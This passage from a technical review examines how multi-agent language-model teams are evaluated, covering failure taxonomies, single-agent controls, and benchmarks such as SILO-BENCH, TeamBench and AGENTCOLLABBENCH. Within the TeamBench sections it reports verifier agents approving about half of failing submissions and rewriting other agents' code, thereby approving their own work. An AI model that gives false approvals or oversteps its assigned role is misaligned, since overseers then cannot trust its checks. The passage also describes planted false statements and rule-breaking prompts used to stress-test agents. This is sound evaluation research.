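| Tools and evidence | 1,430 | 44.5% | Agents fail to find the evidence they need or to connect it to the question (715) |
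| Reasoning and understanding of the task | 1,390 | 43.3% | An agent guesses or makes an unsupported assumption (764) |
| Communication and deliberation | 456 | 14.2% | An agent contributes little or nothing (186) |

Human annotators checked the taxonomy on 200 of the failed runs. They first described the faults in their own words, without seeing the taxonomy, and 93.4% of these descriptions fitted one of its specific labels. They then applied the taxonomy themselves, and their final labels matched the automatic ones well, with an F1 of 0.91 for the broad categories and 0.84 for the specific labels. Both results support the taxonomy as a description of failed debates.

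Pitre and colleagues conclude that most failures come from poor recovery and poor consensus rather than isolated mistakes in the first round. But a debate that contains a mistake and ends with a wrong answer has almost by definition failed to recover from it. Given how the researchers chose the runs, a figure near 95% is expected and is weak evidence about teamwork in particular.

Their data cover six subjects other than programming. In 40.6% of these debates, the first-round majority was wrong and stayed wrong, while in only 3.6% a correct majority ended up wrong. More than nine in ten wrong outcomes therefore began with a wrong majority. Discussion corrected a wrong majority in another 20.7% of debates, so on balance it did much more good than harm. Most of the failures were existing errors that the debate did not fix, and a single agent might well have made the same ones.

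In 13.5% of debates, at least one agent had the correct answer at the start and the group overrode it. A correct minority prevailed over a wrong majority in only 5.8%. The correct minority lost in 11.4% of debates with three agents and in 17.7% with seven. These debates get the same final score as those in which no agent knew the answer, although the first problem calls for a better way to weigh disagreement and the second for better information. On two sets of questions that require several pieces of evidence, giving the agents retrieved texts cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%.

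These were debates over a shared question, with little division of labour. Pitre and colleagues acknowledge that their runs do not represent long projects in which agents coordinate mainly through files, tools and memory. When every agent answers the whole question, there is little opportunity for a fact to be lost between one agent's notes and another's draft, as happened in the bus report. Poor sharing of information accounts for only 29 of the 3,211 runs, but that low count may reflect the setting more than the agents' skill.

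### Why failed runs are not enough

Failed runs can support the weaker claim that final scores do not show why a team failed, and the phone agent and the overruled minorities are good evidence for it. The stronger claim, that a good score can conceal a coordination failure, is about runs that passed, so failed runs cannot show how common such cases are.

Failed runs alone cannot show that a fault is harmful. Suppose a team succeeds in 500 runs and fails in 500, and the checker skips its check in 300 of the failures. To tell whether skipping the check is harmful, we also need to know how often the checker skips it in the successful runs.

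| Successful runs with a skipped check | Failure rate when the checker skips the check | Failure rate when it does the check |
|---|---|---|
| 300 of 500 | 50% | 50% |
| 50 of 500 | 86% | 31% |
| 0 of 500 | 100% | 29% |

In all three cases, an annotator who reads only the failed runs finds that 60% of them skipped the check. But in the top row the check makes no difference to the result, while in the bottom row every run without it fails. The example also complicates the case against final scores. When a fault occurs more often in successful runs, the score misses more instances of it, but there is also weaker evidence that the fault does any harm on these tasks.

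The MAST paper includes successful runs in which failure modes occur, and Sebin and colleagues compared successful and failed runs in their outage study. More than 90% of the successful runs with Kimi-K2 contained step repetition, which MAST classes as a failure. But an agent handling an outage has good reason to query the same measurement repeatedly to see whether a service is recovering. Incorrect verification was 52% more common in Gemini-3-Flash's failed runs than in its successful ones. Sebin and colleagues call it the strongest predictor of failure but also list it among the faults from which an agent can recover.

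Pitre and colleagues had a language model label errors in 500 debates that ended with the correct answer. The model was not given the outcome, and it found at least one error in 91.2% of the debates. Many of these errors were in one agent's reasoning or use of evidence, but 51% of the debates had a fault in reaching consensus, 37% a fault in recovery and 14% a fault in coordination. If the labels are right, coordination failures are common even in debates that reach the correct answer.

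The exact rates are open to doubt because the human annotators had validated the labels only on failed runs, and a model told to list errors may report trivial ones. For example, the model often flagged weakly challenged reasoning in successful debates.

The comparison with failed debates is even more doubtful. Agents reached premature consensus in 71% of the failures and 20% of the successes, but the model that labelled the failures knew that they were failures and may have judged a consensus premature because the answer was wrong. In another part of the study, Pitre and colleagues paired 152 correct debates with 152 incorrect ones on the same questions, and the annotating model did not know the outcomes. It found premature consensus in 134 of the 304 debates, divided almost equally between correct and incorrect ones.

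Much of the difference between 71% and 20% may therefore come from hindsight, or from harder questions among the failures. The labels are also noisy. Two independent rounds of annotation agreed in 81.2% of the paired debates on whether premature consensus was present (a kappa of 0.62), and labeling errors can obscure a real difference. Better labels would reduce this problem, but to learn whether premature agreement causes teams to answer incorrectly, researchers need to make some teams check before they agree and compare their results with those of other teams on the same questions.

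## Experiments that hold the task fixed and change the teamwork

Another way to look for causes is to vary the need for teamwork. An experimenter gives the same model the same task in two forms, one that a single agent can do alone (the single-agent control) and one that several agents must do together. If nothing else differs, the need to coordinate explains the difference in scores.

For the bus report, the control would be one agent with the tools, sources and instructions of all four. If it wrote a sound report in 90 of 100 runs and the team did so in 70, teamwork would have lowered the success rate by 20 percentage points. Evaluators could measure this drop without reading any traces.

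But keeping everything else equal is difficult. *The Specification Gap* (2026) compares a single coding agent with agents that each write part of the same program. Even with a full specification, the split agents scored 25 to 30 percentage points lower. This gap doesn't measure coordination alone, because the single agent could also see the code that sets up the program's data, while the others had to guess, for example, whether the data would be in a list or a dictionary. When a further experiment varied access to this code, coordination accounted for 16 to 20 points and the missing information for 11 to 15.

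### Information split among up to 100 agents

*SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built around this comparison. Each of its 30 tasks is a small computing problem, and a program divides the data equally among 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 agents. No agent can solve the problem from its own share of the data. The agents exchange messages or files for up to 100 rounds, and each submits an answer. The success rate is the proportion of agents whose answer is correct.

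The tasks have three levels, based on how much communication they require. In aggregation tasks, such as finding the largest number, one agent can collect a partial result from each of the others. In neighbour tasks, such as computing running totals, an agent mainly needs results from the agents next to it. In reshuffling tasks, such as sorting, any agent may need data from any other.

For the control, one agent receives all the data and answers directly. Liu and colleagues then calculate the share of the single agent's success that the team loses:

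relative coordination cost = 1 − SR(k agents) / SR(1 agent)

where SR is the success rate. On the reshuffling tasks, for example, a single agent succeeded 80.0% of the time and teams of two 41.0%, so the cost is 1 − 41/80 = 48.8%. The table gives the results for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Each cell contains the relative cost and, in brackets, the success rates of the single agent and of the team, in per cent.

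| Agents | Aggregation | Neighbour | Reshuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.2% (96.7 → 82.0) | 31.1% (90.0 → 62.0) | 48.8% (80.0 → 41.0) |
| 5 | 30.3% (93.3 → 65.0) | 32.9% (70.0 → 47.0) | 70.0% (73.3 → 22.0) |
| 10 | 33.1% (76.7 → 51.3) | 70.0% (73.3 → 22.0) | 85.0% (60.0 → 9.0) |
| 20 | 24.2% (63.3 → 48.0) | 61.8% (36.7 → 14.0) | 83.8% (43.3 → 7.0) |
| 50 | 45.9% (33.3 → 18.0) | 80.0% (30.0 → 6.0) | 100% (26.7 → 0.0) |
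| 100 | 50.0% (20.0 → 10.0) | 62.4% (13.3 → 5.0) | 100% (10.0 → 0.0) |

The team did worse than the single agent in all 18 comparisons, and the loss was greatest where the task required the most communication. The increase in relative loss with team size is harder to interpret. Each row compares the team and the single agent on the same task, but the task gets harder from one row to the next because the amount of data grows with the number of agents. The single agent's own success on the aggregation tasks falls from 96.7% to 20.0%. Ratios also exaggerate differences between small numbers. With 100 agents, the aggregation teams lost half of the single agent's success, but this was only 10 points, compared with almost 15 points for teams of two.

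The size of the losses is also uncertain because the paper contains two sets of success rates for this model. The two-agent rates in the table average 61.7%, but a separate summary by team size gives an average of 34.4%. With the lower figure, the relative loss for two agents would be about 61% rather than 31%. The two sets are much closer for the largest teams. It seems safe to conclude that splitting the data substantially reduced success, but not to rely on any single percentage.

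### Gathering information and combining it

To find where the answers went wrong, Liu and colleagues compared the success rate with a partial-correctness score. On aggregation tasks, this score is the share of agents whose answers fall within a tolerance of the truth. On neighbour tasks, it is the share of elements an agent computed correctly. On reshuffling tasks, it is the length of the longest correctly ordered subsequence as a share of the full sequence's length.

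The researchers reason that an agent could hardly produce a nearly correct answer without the other agents' data, so such an answer suggests that the information arrived and the agent combined it badly. DeepSeek-V3.1, the strongest of the three models in the study, had a partial score of 88.0% on the aggregation tasks and a success rate of 62.0%. The researchers attribute this 26-point gap to agents combining the information badly. On the reshuffling tasks, teams of 50 or more agents never succeeded but had partial scores of 8 to 16%.

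The inference has a weakness, since an agent can also get close to the truth with incomplete data. If it averages the numbers from 30 of 100 teammates, the result may well be within the tolerance. The low partial scores on the reshuffling tasks are even less informative. A random arrangement of 400 numbers typically contains an ordered subsequence of about 35 numbers, or 9%, so an agent could earn such a score on a sorting task without sorting anything.

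The logs provide more direct evidence. Liu and colleagues classified about 300 runs by means of fixed rules, and two annotators reviewed a sample. In 86 runs, an agent had received all the data it needed and still gave a wrong answer, such as 619 instead of 620. These runs clearly fit the description of information that agents gathered but failed to combine. In 90 runs, the agents submitted different answers. The most common fault, with 112 runs, was that an agent submitted its answer too early. In one case, an agent computed a checksum after hearing from only 28 of 100 agents. (A run can have more than one fault.)

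The most common fault in the logs is incomplete gathering, which doesn't fit the claim that agents gather well and combine badly. Liu and colleagues count an agent's decision that it has enough information as part of reasoning rather than communication. This is defensible, but stopping too early calls for a rule about when an agent may submit, while arithmetic errors call for a calculator or a second check.

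The researchers also added a round in which the agents discussed their strategy before exchanging any data. With DeepSeek-V3.1 and direct messages, this raised the success rate from 11.5% to 17.8% on reshuffling tasks and from 39.9% to 47.2% on neighbour tasks, but most attempts at both still failed.

### Two agents with half a puzzle each

Comparing a team with one agent that has all the data doesn't show whether merging partial information is hard even without a partner. *The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an additional control. Its 32 puzzles are spatial (such as finding a way through a maze), relational (such as answering questions about a family tree) or about constraints (such as scheduling meetings across time zones). A program splits each puzzle into two partial views, neither of which is enough to solve it.

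The researchers ran 11 models on each puzzle in three ways. In the first, one agent received the complete puzzle and could revise its answer once. In the second, an additional control, one agent received both partial views and had to merge them itself. In the third, two agents running the same model received one view each and could talk for up to 50 exchanges. The collaboration tax is the difference between the score of the agent with the complete puzzle and the pair's score. Scores range from 0 to 1, with credit for partial solutions.

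| Type of puzzle | One agent, complete puzzle | One agent, both partial views | Two agents, one view each | Coordination's share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.748 | 0.699 | 0.426 | 85% |
| Relational | 0.897 | 0.869 | 0.697 | 86% |
| Constraints | 0.867 | 0.841 | 0.738 | 80% |

A lone agent scored 0.03 to 0.05 lower when it had to merge the views, and dividing the views between two agents lowered the score by a further 0.10 to 0.27. Most of the loss therefore came from having to work with a partner. On average, pairs scored about 28% lower than one agent with the complete puzzle.

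Sun and colleagues also prove that an ideal single agent would never do worse than a pair, because the complete puzzle contains both views and the agent could reach any conclusion the pair might reach. Real models are not ideal, so the tax can be negative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro both did better in pairs than alone on the constraint puzzles. A real model's solo score is therefore a useful benchmark for a team, but a team can exceed it.

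Stronger models lose less by working in pairs. The weakest models lost about half of their score, whereas GPT-5 lost 6%, averaging 0.994 alone and 0.932 in a pair. Newer models may lose even less on these puzzles. But the study uses easy puzzles, so that a lone agent's failures don't obscure the losses from coordination, and it tests only pairs. Its results are therefore weak evidence of how much performance ten agents would lose to coordination on a long software project.

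### Where the conversations failed

Unlike the scores, transcripts can show what went wrong between the two agents. A language model described 700 failed conversations, and Sun and colleagues grouped the descriptions into 16 themes and then into four stages. In these stages, agents have to base their claims on information that one of them has (grounding), ask for what they lack (querying), combine their views (integration) and check the proposed answer by working it out again (re-derivation).

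The researchers then wrote one instruction for each stage and added all four to the prompt. Together, the instructions recovered 38.3% of the tax. To see which instructions mattered, the researchers left them out one at a time. The last column of the table gives the share of the tax that the other three recovered each time.

| Stage | Example of a failure | Added instruction | Recovered without it |
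|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | An agent reports walls on a street map with rows and columns swapped | Cite your own view or your partner's message for every figure | 27.7% |
| Querying | Two agents take turns announcing clues, and neither asks for one | Ask your partner a specific question in your second message | 18.4% |
| Integration | Two agents agree on the first move through a maze and stop | List the facts from both views before proposing an answer | 36.3% |
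| Re-derivation | An agent proposes a route through a wall on its own map and ends the conversation | Let the other agent recompute the answer before you finish | 9.9% |

The instruction to recompute the answer seems to matter most. Without it, the other three recovered only about a tenth of the tax. Only its removal produced a 95% confidence interval entirely below the one for all four instructions. The intervals are wide, about 14 points on either side of each estimate.

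This result shows how a pattern in the traces can mislead an engineer looking for a remedy. An LLM judge had checked every paired run for the four behaviours, and integration was the strongest single predictor of the tax, so an engineer with only these labels might have started there. But leaving out the integration instruction hardly changed the result, which was 36.3% without it and 38.3% with it. The labels correctly identified a difference between good and bad conversations, but not the instruction the agents needed most. One possible reason is that an agent can't recompute an answer without combining the two views, so the instruction to recompute may already bring about integration.

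The labels are only moderately reliable. Four experts independently labelled 100 runs. They agreed reasonably well on integration (a kappa of 0.69) but less well on grounding (0.40), because it is hard to trace every figure in a long conversation. The judge found none of the four faults in about 13% of the failed runs, so either it missed something or the list is incomplete.

With the instructions, the agents wrote longer messages but took fewer turns (15.9 on average, down from 18.2), so the improvement did not come simply from having more turns. The size of the improvement is less certain. The main analysis gives an average score gain of 0.079, while another comparison in the same paper, covering 31 of the puzzles, gives 0.037. Either way, pairs with all four instructions still scored well below a single agent.

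### Roles set by permissions or by the prompt

*TeamBench* forces agents to coordinate by splitting permissions among them, rather than information as in the puzzles above. The planner can read the full specification but not touch the files, the executor can edit the files but sees only a short brief, and the verifier can read both but only approve or reject the result. Many real teams have no such barriers, and agents' roles are set only by their prompts.

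The experiment compared teams with enforced roles and teams with prompt-only roles on the same 25 tasks, using models from three companies. The enforced teams passed 40.5% of their runs and the prompt-only teams 42.7%, so the two arrangements look equivalent by pass rate.

The traces differ more. In the prompt-only teams, verifiers tried 256 times to edit the executor's code instead of judging it, compared with 72 times in the enforced teams. A verifier that rewrites the code ends up approving its own work, so it is no longer an independent check. But enforcement barely changed the overall share of turns that violated a role, which was 6.4% in the prompt-only teams and 6.2% in the enforced ones. The executor took over the planning more often under enforcement, 416 times compared with 261, probably because it could no longer read the specification and had to work out the missing parts.

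The experiment can't isolate the effect of permissions, because the prompt-only agents also shared their message history. A third arrangement, with enforced roles and a shared history, could have separated the two effects, but technical failures removed about a third of its runs. The experiment is also too small to establish that the pass rates are equal. With about 150 runs of each kind, and ignoring the gain from using the same tasks, it had at least an 80% chance of detecting only differences of about 16 points or more. The same chance of detecting a real difference of 2.2 points would require almost 7,900 runs of each kind. The takeovers may have been harmless on these tasks, or they may have done harm that the experiment was too small to detect.

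*TeamBench* also measures a handover, which is rare. The researchers listed the task-critical words and values in each specification and counted how many appeared at later stages of 792 runs. On average, the planner's messages contained 79% of them, but the executor's commands and their outputs contained only 24%. Of the critical items that the planner passed on, an average of 21% appeared in the executor's work. Most of the apparent loss therefore occurred after the planner had sent the information, which an engineer might not have guessed from the failed result. But the count understates what the executor used, because the executor can write code that follows an instruction such as "reject negative amounts" without repeating any of those words.

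### Verifiers that approve failing work

Another experiment tested all 27 ways of assigning three models to the three roles. When the verifier gave a verdict, it approved 49.4% of the submissions that the grading program rejected. This false acceptance rate was 36% for GPT-5.4 Mini, 60% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 77% for Gemini 3 Flash. The verifier wrongly rejected only 6.6% of correct submissions.

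The 49.4% rate excludes the 942 of 2,025 runs in which the verifier gave no valid verdict. Counting these runs as rejected failures lowers the rate to 22.3%, which probably understates false acceptance a little because it assumes that the work was bad in every one of them. The lower rate suits an engineer who treats a missing verdict as a rejection, while the higher one is more useful for judging how far to trust an actual approval. On tasks whose grading had passed additional checks, the rate was 38.7%, which suggests that faulty grading doesn't explain the problem.

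The researchers also tested the verifier's value by removing it. On 155 tasks with Gemini 3 Flash in every role, teams scored 5.5 points higher without a verifier. Removing the planner instead lowered the score by 2.4 points. These comparisons use only outcome scores, but they narrow the fault down to one role. Learning what the verifier did wrong requires a trace. In a task based on a bug in Django, a web framework, the executor had written a patch that would have improved the score. The verifier asked for an unnecessary safeguard, and the executor broke a test that had been passing when it added the safeguard.

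On average, the full teams scored only 0.5 points more than a single agent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This average seems to combine gains and losses. Teams gained 15.7 points on the 20% of tasks where the single agent scored lowest, but lost between 6.8 and 10.1 points on the 60% where it scored highest. *TeamBench* concludes that teams help when a single agent struggles.

Part of this pattern could arise without any teamwork. An agent's score varies from run to run, so the tasks with its lowest scores will include some where it was unlucky. If the same agent repeated all the tasks, it would tend to improve on those with its lowest scores and do worse on those with its highest. Results varied considerably in the experiment with 27 combinations, where 28.9% of the results for a given team and task changed between repetitions. The researchers could remove this distortion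 by using one set of single-agent runs to sort the tasks and another to compare with the teams.

People also took part, in 40 sessions under similar rules. Of the 17 sessions in which one person worked with two AI agents, 16 ended in approval, although the submissions passed only 79% of the individual checks on average and four passed them all. Half of these sessions lasted three minutes or less. Teams of three people worked for a median of 26 minutes and approved all 11 of their submissions. None of the 11 passed every check, though this count is a lower bound because the researchers graded the work afterwards and could not fully reproduce one of the tests. The average submission passed only 60% of the checks.

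The human results weaken the case that false acceptance is unique to language models. Only four of the 32 questionnaires from the human teams listed missed verification as a major cause of trouble, while 14 listed information that was missing across roles. *TeamBench* contrasts the few complaints about verification with the AI verifiers' high error rate. But people rarely complain about errors they haven't noticed, and the approvals suggest that many went unnoticed. The sample is too small, and the tasks too different between groups, to rank people against models.

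### Five ways to organise the same agents

The studies so far mostly compare one form of teamwork with none. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared four forms with a single agent on six benchmarks, including web search, financial analysis and software repair. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave every arrangement the same tools, prompts and computing budget. Independent agents worked separately, and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them. Centralised teams formed a star around a lead agent. Decentralised teams debated in a full mesh, and hybrid teams had a lead agent and some direct links between the other agents.

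| Arrangement | Success rate | Failures relative to a single agent | Trace-level error amplification | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 | 7.2 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 | 11.4 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 | 26.1 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 | 44.3 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 | 27.7 |

Kim and colleagues report a trace-level amplification of 17.2 for independent agents. This measure uses the tokens in the traces to estimate how much extra work results from coordination failures, so 17.2 doesn't mean that the agents gave 17 times as many wrong answers. The task-level measure divides a team's failure rate by the single agent's, and Kim and colleagues put it at about 1.1 to 1.3. The averages in the table give 1.18 for independent agents and almost exactly 1 for the other three arrangements.

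It is unclear how the trace-level measure relates to a team's quality. Independent agents have the highest value, although they don't communicate and the study's classification of errors records no coordination failures for them. The values also did not predict success after controlling for other measures, such as efficiency (p = 0.66). A term combining amplification with single-agent performance was significant, suggesting that amplification matters more on tasks where a single agent already does well. But each arrangement has a single value for all benchmarks, so the analysis cannot show whether runs with more amplification failed more often than others with the same arrangement. The process measure suggests a drastic difference between arrangements, while the outcome scores, which are easier to interpret, differ only modestly.

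The average change from using a team instead of a single agent was −0.3% over all six benchmarks and all arrangements, but the effects on some benchmarks were much larger. In financial analysis, centralised teams scored 63.1% and single agents 34.9%, a relative improvement of 80.8%. In PlanCraft, which involves making objects in Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent. Teams of independent agents scored 17.0%, compared with 56.8% for a single agent, a relative decline of 70.0%.

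The traces suggest that these results depend on whether the task can be usefully divided among agents. To make a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and finished in three turns. A centralised team assigned one agent to the recipe, one to the inventory and one to the crafting, although only the crafting needed doing. In the financial tasks, by contrast, agents could study news, company filings and business operations in parallel before the lead combined their findings.

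On the financial tasks, independent agents exchanged no messages but still scored about 55%, a 57% improvement on the single agent. Parallel work alone could therefore have produced roughly 20 of the 28 points that centralised teams gained, so the lead agent's coordination added at most the remaining eight. Comparing the outcome scores of different arrangements separates these two effects, which a trace of a successful centralised run might not.

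Kim and colleagues estimate that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. This resembles the pattern in *TeamBench*, which Kim also led. The threshold rule chose the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations, but the term for it in their model was no longer significant after they allowed for similarities between runs on the same benchmark. Because the study used only six benchmarks, the threshold is best treated as a rough guide.

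### What a control can reveal

Two-agent teams averaged an 82% success rate on the aggregation tasks in *SILO-BENCH*. That looks good on its own, and only a comparison with the single agent's 96.7% shows that coordination must have failed in some of the runs. By the formula for comparing two success rates, about 65 runs of each kind would be enough to detect such a gap. This counts against the stronger claim about final scores. Evaluators miss some coordination failures only because they have nothing to compare a good score with, and another set of outcome scores would fix that.

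The control can miss coordination failures too, because it measures only the net effect of teamwork. If parallel work adds 20 points to a team's score and faulty handovers take away 20, the team scores the same as a single agent. An evaluator may then conclude that teamwork makes no difference, even though fixing the handovers would raise the team's score by 20 points. For the same reason, the average of −0.3% in the study by Kim and colleagues does not show that teamwork had no effect.

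A control also doesn't show where the fault lies. Experimenters can narrow it down by removing an agent or an instruction and scoring the team again, as with the verifier and the four instructions for pairs. But they need new runs for each part they test, and they have to think of testing the faulty one. A trace can help them choose, as when the counts of critical words pointed to the executor's end of the handover. Labels such as those in MAST are useful for the same purpose, if an experiment follows.

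Finally, the comparison requires a task that one agent can do. If two hospitals may not share their patients' records, no single agent can see all the data, so the evaluator has no single-agent control. The evaluator can build an artificial version with invented records, let one agent see everything, and measure the loss there. This assumes that the agents would coordinate the same way on the real records, and the evaluator needs traces from the real system to check that.

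## Benchmarks that measure how agents work together

A single-agent control measures the net effect of teamwork but doesn't describe how the agents worked together. Several recent benchmarks describe this with a number, such as the share of a team's actions that contributed to the result. Such a number is useful if it predicts success or measures something else that users care about, but not if it merely restates the success rate. A number that a program can compute from logged events also avoids the errors that an LLM judge adds when it interprets them.

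### Four dimensions of evaluation

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) surveys how researchers train agent teams and proposes four dimensions for auditing a benchmark.

| Dimension | What it covers | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | Whether the result is right | Success rate |
| Parallelism efficiency | Whether working side by side saves time | Time without parallel work divided by the team's time |
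| Collaboration quality | Redundant messages, quality of agreement, diversity in debate | Duplicate messages as a share of all messages between agents |
| Protocol overhead | What coordination costs, and how errors and attacks spread | Tokens spent on coordination as a share of all tokens |

If one agent needed 40 minutes for the bus report and the team needed 16, the parallelism efficiency would be 2.5. If the team used 30,000 of its 120,000 tokens for messages and orchestration, the overhead would be 25%.

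Zhang requires a benchmark for agent teams to report at least three of the four dimensions, and finds that most benchmarks report only task success. This finding applies only to the papers Zhang selected, and the survey's own table shows slightly broader reporting. Of the 13 benchmarks it lists, five report success alone, and another five add at least a partial measure of cost, tool use or time. Those ten were designed for single agents, so their omission of teamwork is unsurprising. None of the open benchmarks for teams covers all four dimensions either.

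The gap matters because, as with Anthropic's research system, a higher success rate may come from more computation rather than better coordination. Zhang argues that evaluators need a measure of parallelism to tell the two apart. Such a measure doesn't seem sufficient, since twenty agents making independent attempts also finish quickly. Giving a single agent the same computing budget, as Kim and colleagues did, is a more direct test.

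### Milestones and ratings

MultiAgentBench (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2025) scores milestones as well as the final result. According to Zhang, it covers task success and, depending on the task, parts of parallelism and collaboration quality. For the bus report, the milestones might be finding the prices, establishing the status of the grant, finishing the draft and checking it. A team that did everything except the check would earn 75% instead of zero.

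*AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports both a partial score and a success rate for teams of 3 to 20 agents in an online role-playing game. The agents have different skills and must cooperate to gather materials, make objects or defeat monsters. A program checks the state of the game to measure how much of a task the team has achieved, such as gathering three of five logs. Teams built on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini made almost the same progress on average, with partial scores of 62.7% and 62.6%, but the Claude Haiku 4.5 teams completed 45% of the tasks and the GPT-5 Mini teams completed 36%.

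A milestone score measures progress rather than teamwork, because one agent may have reached every milestone while the others did nothing. MultiAgentBench therefore scores coordination separately. *AGENTCOLLABBENCH* (Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) describes MultiAgentBench's coordination signals as qualitative, which makes them harder to reproduce than a count of logged events. Shu and colleagues similarly object to any method that asks a language model to rate coordination from one to five, because the ratings are subjective and can change when evaluators replace the judge. As with the labels in the study of failed debates, knowing the outcome can also influence these ratings, which may then partly repeat the final score.

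### The share of actions that contributed

Shu and colleagues propose a narrower task for the judge. Their measure, Causal Collaboration Effectiveness (CCE), is the share of a team's actions that contributed to the result:

CCE = contributing actions / all actions

An action is one tool call or one chat message. The judge first marks the actions that directly achieved the goal, such as crafting a magic staff for a wizard. It then works backwards through the run, round by round, and marks every action that enabled an already marked one. A failed run scores zero. In the published example, a lumberjack, a woodworker and a wizard took 27 actions to make the staff, and 12 of them contributed, so the score is 44.4%.

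Suppose the bus team produces a correct report in ten actions.

| Action | Agent | What the agent does | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lead | Asks for bus prices and grants | – |
| 2 | Researcher | Looks up bus prices | 1 |
| 3 | Researcher | Looks up bus timetables | 1 |
| 4 | Researcher | Finds that the grant has closed | 1 |
| 5 | Researcher | Saves the prices and the grant's status in a shared file | 2, 4 |
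| 6 | Lead | Asks for the bus prices again | – |
| 7 | Researcher | Sends the prices again | 2, 6 |
| 8 | Writer | Drafts the report from the file | 5 |
| 9 | Checker | Compares the draft with the file and finds no errors | 5, 8 |
| 10 | Lead | Submits the draft | 8 |

Action 10 delivers the report, so the count starts there. Action 10 depends on 8, which depends on 5, which depends on 2 and 4, which both depend on 1. Six of the ten actions therefore contributed, giving a score of 60%. The timetable search, the repeated request, the reply to it and the check did not contribute. The same method gives each agent a score. Two of the lead's three actions contributed, as did three of the researcher's five, the writer's only action, and none of the checker's.

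The check is hard to score because it found no errors, so the report would have been the same without it. If the lead was waiting for the checker's approval, a judge could reasonably count the check, and the score would rise to 70%. If the judge doesn't count it, the team can raise its score from 60% to 67% by dropping the check, which leaves six useful actions out of nine. Shu and colleagues tell the judge to include any action that was even somewhat helpful. This protects some safeguards, but it also makes the score an upper limit on useful effort.

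The table gives results for the 100 main tasks. The last three columns show three judges' averages for successful runs, calculated by dividing each judge's overall average by the success rate.

| Model | Success rate | CCE, all runs (GPT-4.1 as judge) | CCE, successes (GPT-4.1) | CCE, successes (Claude Sonnet 4) | CCE, successes (Llama-4 Maverick) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52% | 0.320 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
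| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45% | 0.294 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 36% | 0.206 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek R1-70B | 20% | 0.125 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.74 |

The average score of 0.320 includes failed runs, which score zero however much useful work the agents did before failing. Shu and colleagues conclude from this average that less than a third of the actions contributed to success even with the best model, but in successful runs about 60% did. The average therefore largely reflects the success rate, and it cannot be used to predict success because failed runs score zero by definition.

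The average for successful runs adds information, but it depends on the judge. With GPT-4.1 as judge, Claude Haiku 4.5 wasted the smallest share of its actions, which Shu and colleagues report as a finding. With Claude Sonnet 4 as judge, it ranked third. The researchers point out that all three judges ranked the four models in the same order, but that ranking is based on the averages for all runs. Those averages mostly follow the success rates, which don't depend on the judge. The models also succeeded on different tasks, and some tasks may lead to fewer wasted steps than others. A human annotator agreed with the main judge on 69 of 84 actions, a kappa of 0.64.

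Comparing runs with similar results avoids part of this problem. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), for example, reports message counts separately for different ranges of outcome scores, so a model doesn't look inefficient merely because it failed more often.

### Whether a constraint reaches the last agent

Mazumder and colleagues measure specific faults by planting something in a run and tracking what happens to it. Their benchmark has 900 tasks in software and data engineering, for teams of two to six agents. The table shows the four measures and the range of average scores for four models.

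| Measure | What the researchers plant | What they count | Basis | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracer durability | An identifier that the agents should pass on | How far it travels through the team | Exact match | 62.6–94.0% |
| Instruction decay | A rule for one agent, and teammates who invite it to break the rule | Turns that break the rule | LLM judge | 0.9–10.1% |
| Consensus pollution | A false statement in one agent's context | Responses that treat it as true | LLM judge | 17.7–40.3% |
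| Cross-task leakage | Private identifiers in one task | Identifiers that appear in the output of the next task | Exact match | 2.6–4.9% |

In a chain of four agents, an identifier must pass through three handovers. If it reaches the third agent but not the fourth, it has survived two of the three handovers, so tracer durability is 67%. A program can compute this without a judge, but it counts a paraphrased identifier as lost.

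Durability varied with the coordination pattern. With GPT-4.1 mini, it was about 96 to 100% where agents could reach one another directly, 78% where messages branched out from one agent, and 50% where several branches converged on one agent. At each handover, the converging teams lost the identifier between 1.6 and 5 times as often as chains did, depending on the model. In many of these cases, the identifier was in one branch's message but not in the merged response. A similar failure in the bus report would be a lead agent combining three summaries and leaving out the closure of the grant because only one of them mentions it. Mazumder and colleagues wrote each task for a particular pattern, so the patterns were tested on different tasks, but the differences remained when they balanced subject and difficulty.

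These measures cover specific risks, and Mazumder and colleagues did not test whether teams with better scores complete more tasks. Their opening example is a team that prepares a configuration file for deploying software. One agent passes on the name of a verified software image, another names a different image, and the final file contains the wrong one. They write that the file passes every outcome check, but a check for the verified image would catch the error. The trace also shows where the correct name was lost.

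Rule-breaking and false beliefs are harder to measure because they require a judge. Two human annotators agreed at a kappa of 0.74. One of them agreed with GPT-4.1 mini at 0.69 and with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite at 0.60, but the published scores come from a third model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. In one disputed case, the false statement was that traffic used a certain port, and an agent asked whether the traffic on that port was one-way. One annotator read the question as a sign of doubt, but the researchers decided that it took the statement for granted.

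### Messages, reads and writes as a network

*When Agents Coordinate* (Destefanis and Aste, 2026) represents each run as a network instead of using judges. Agents and files are the points, and each message, file write and file read is a timed arrow between them. In the original bus report, the network would have an arrow from the researcher to the notes file but none from the file to the checker. A program could detect that the checker never read the file, but not whether the file contained anything important. The network slightly undercounts file operations because it misses those made through the command line.

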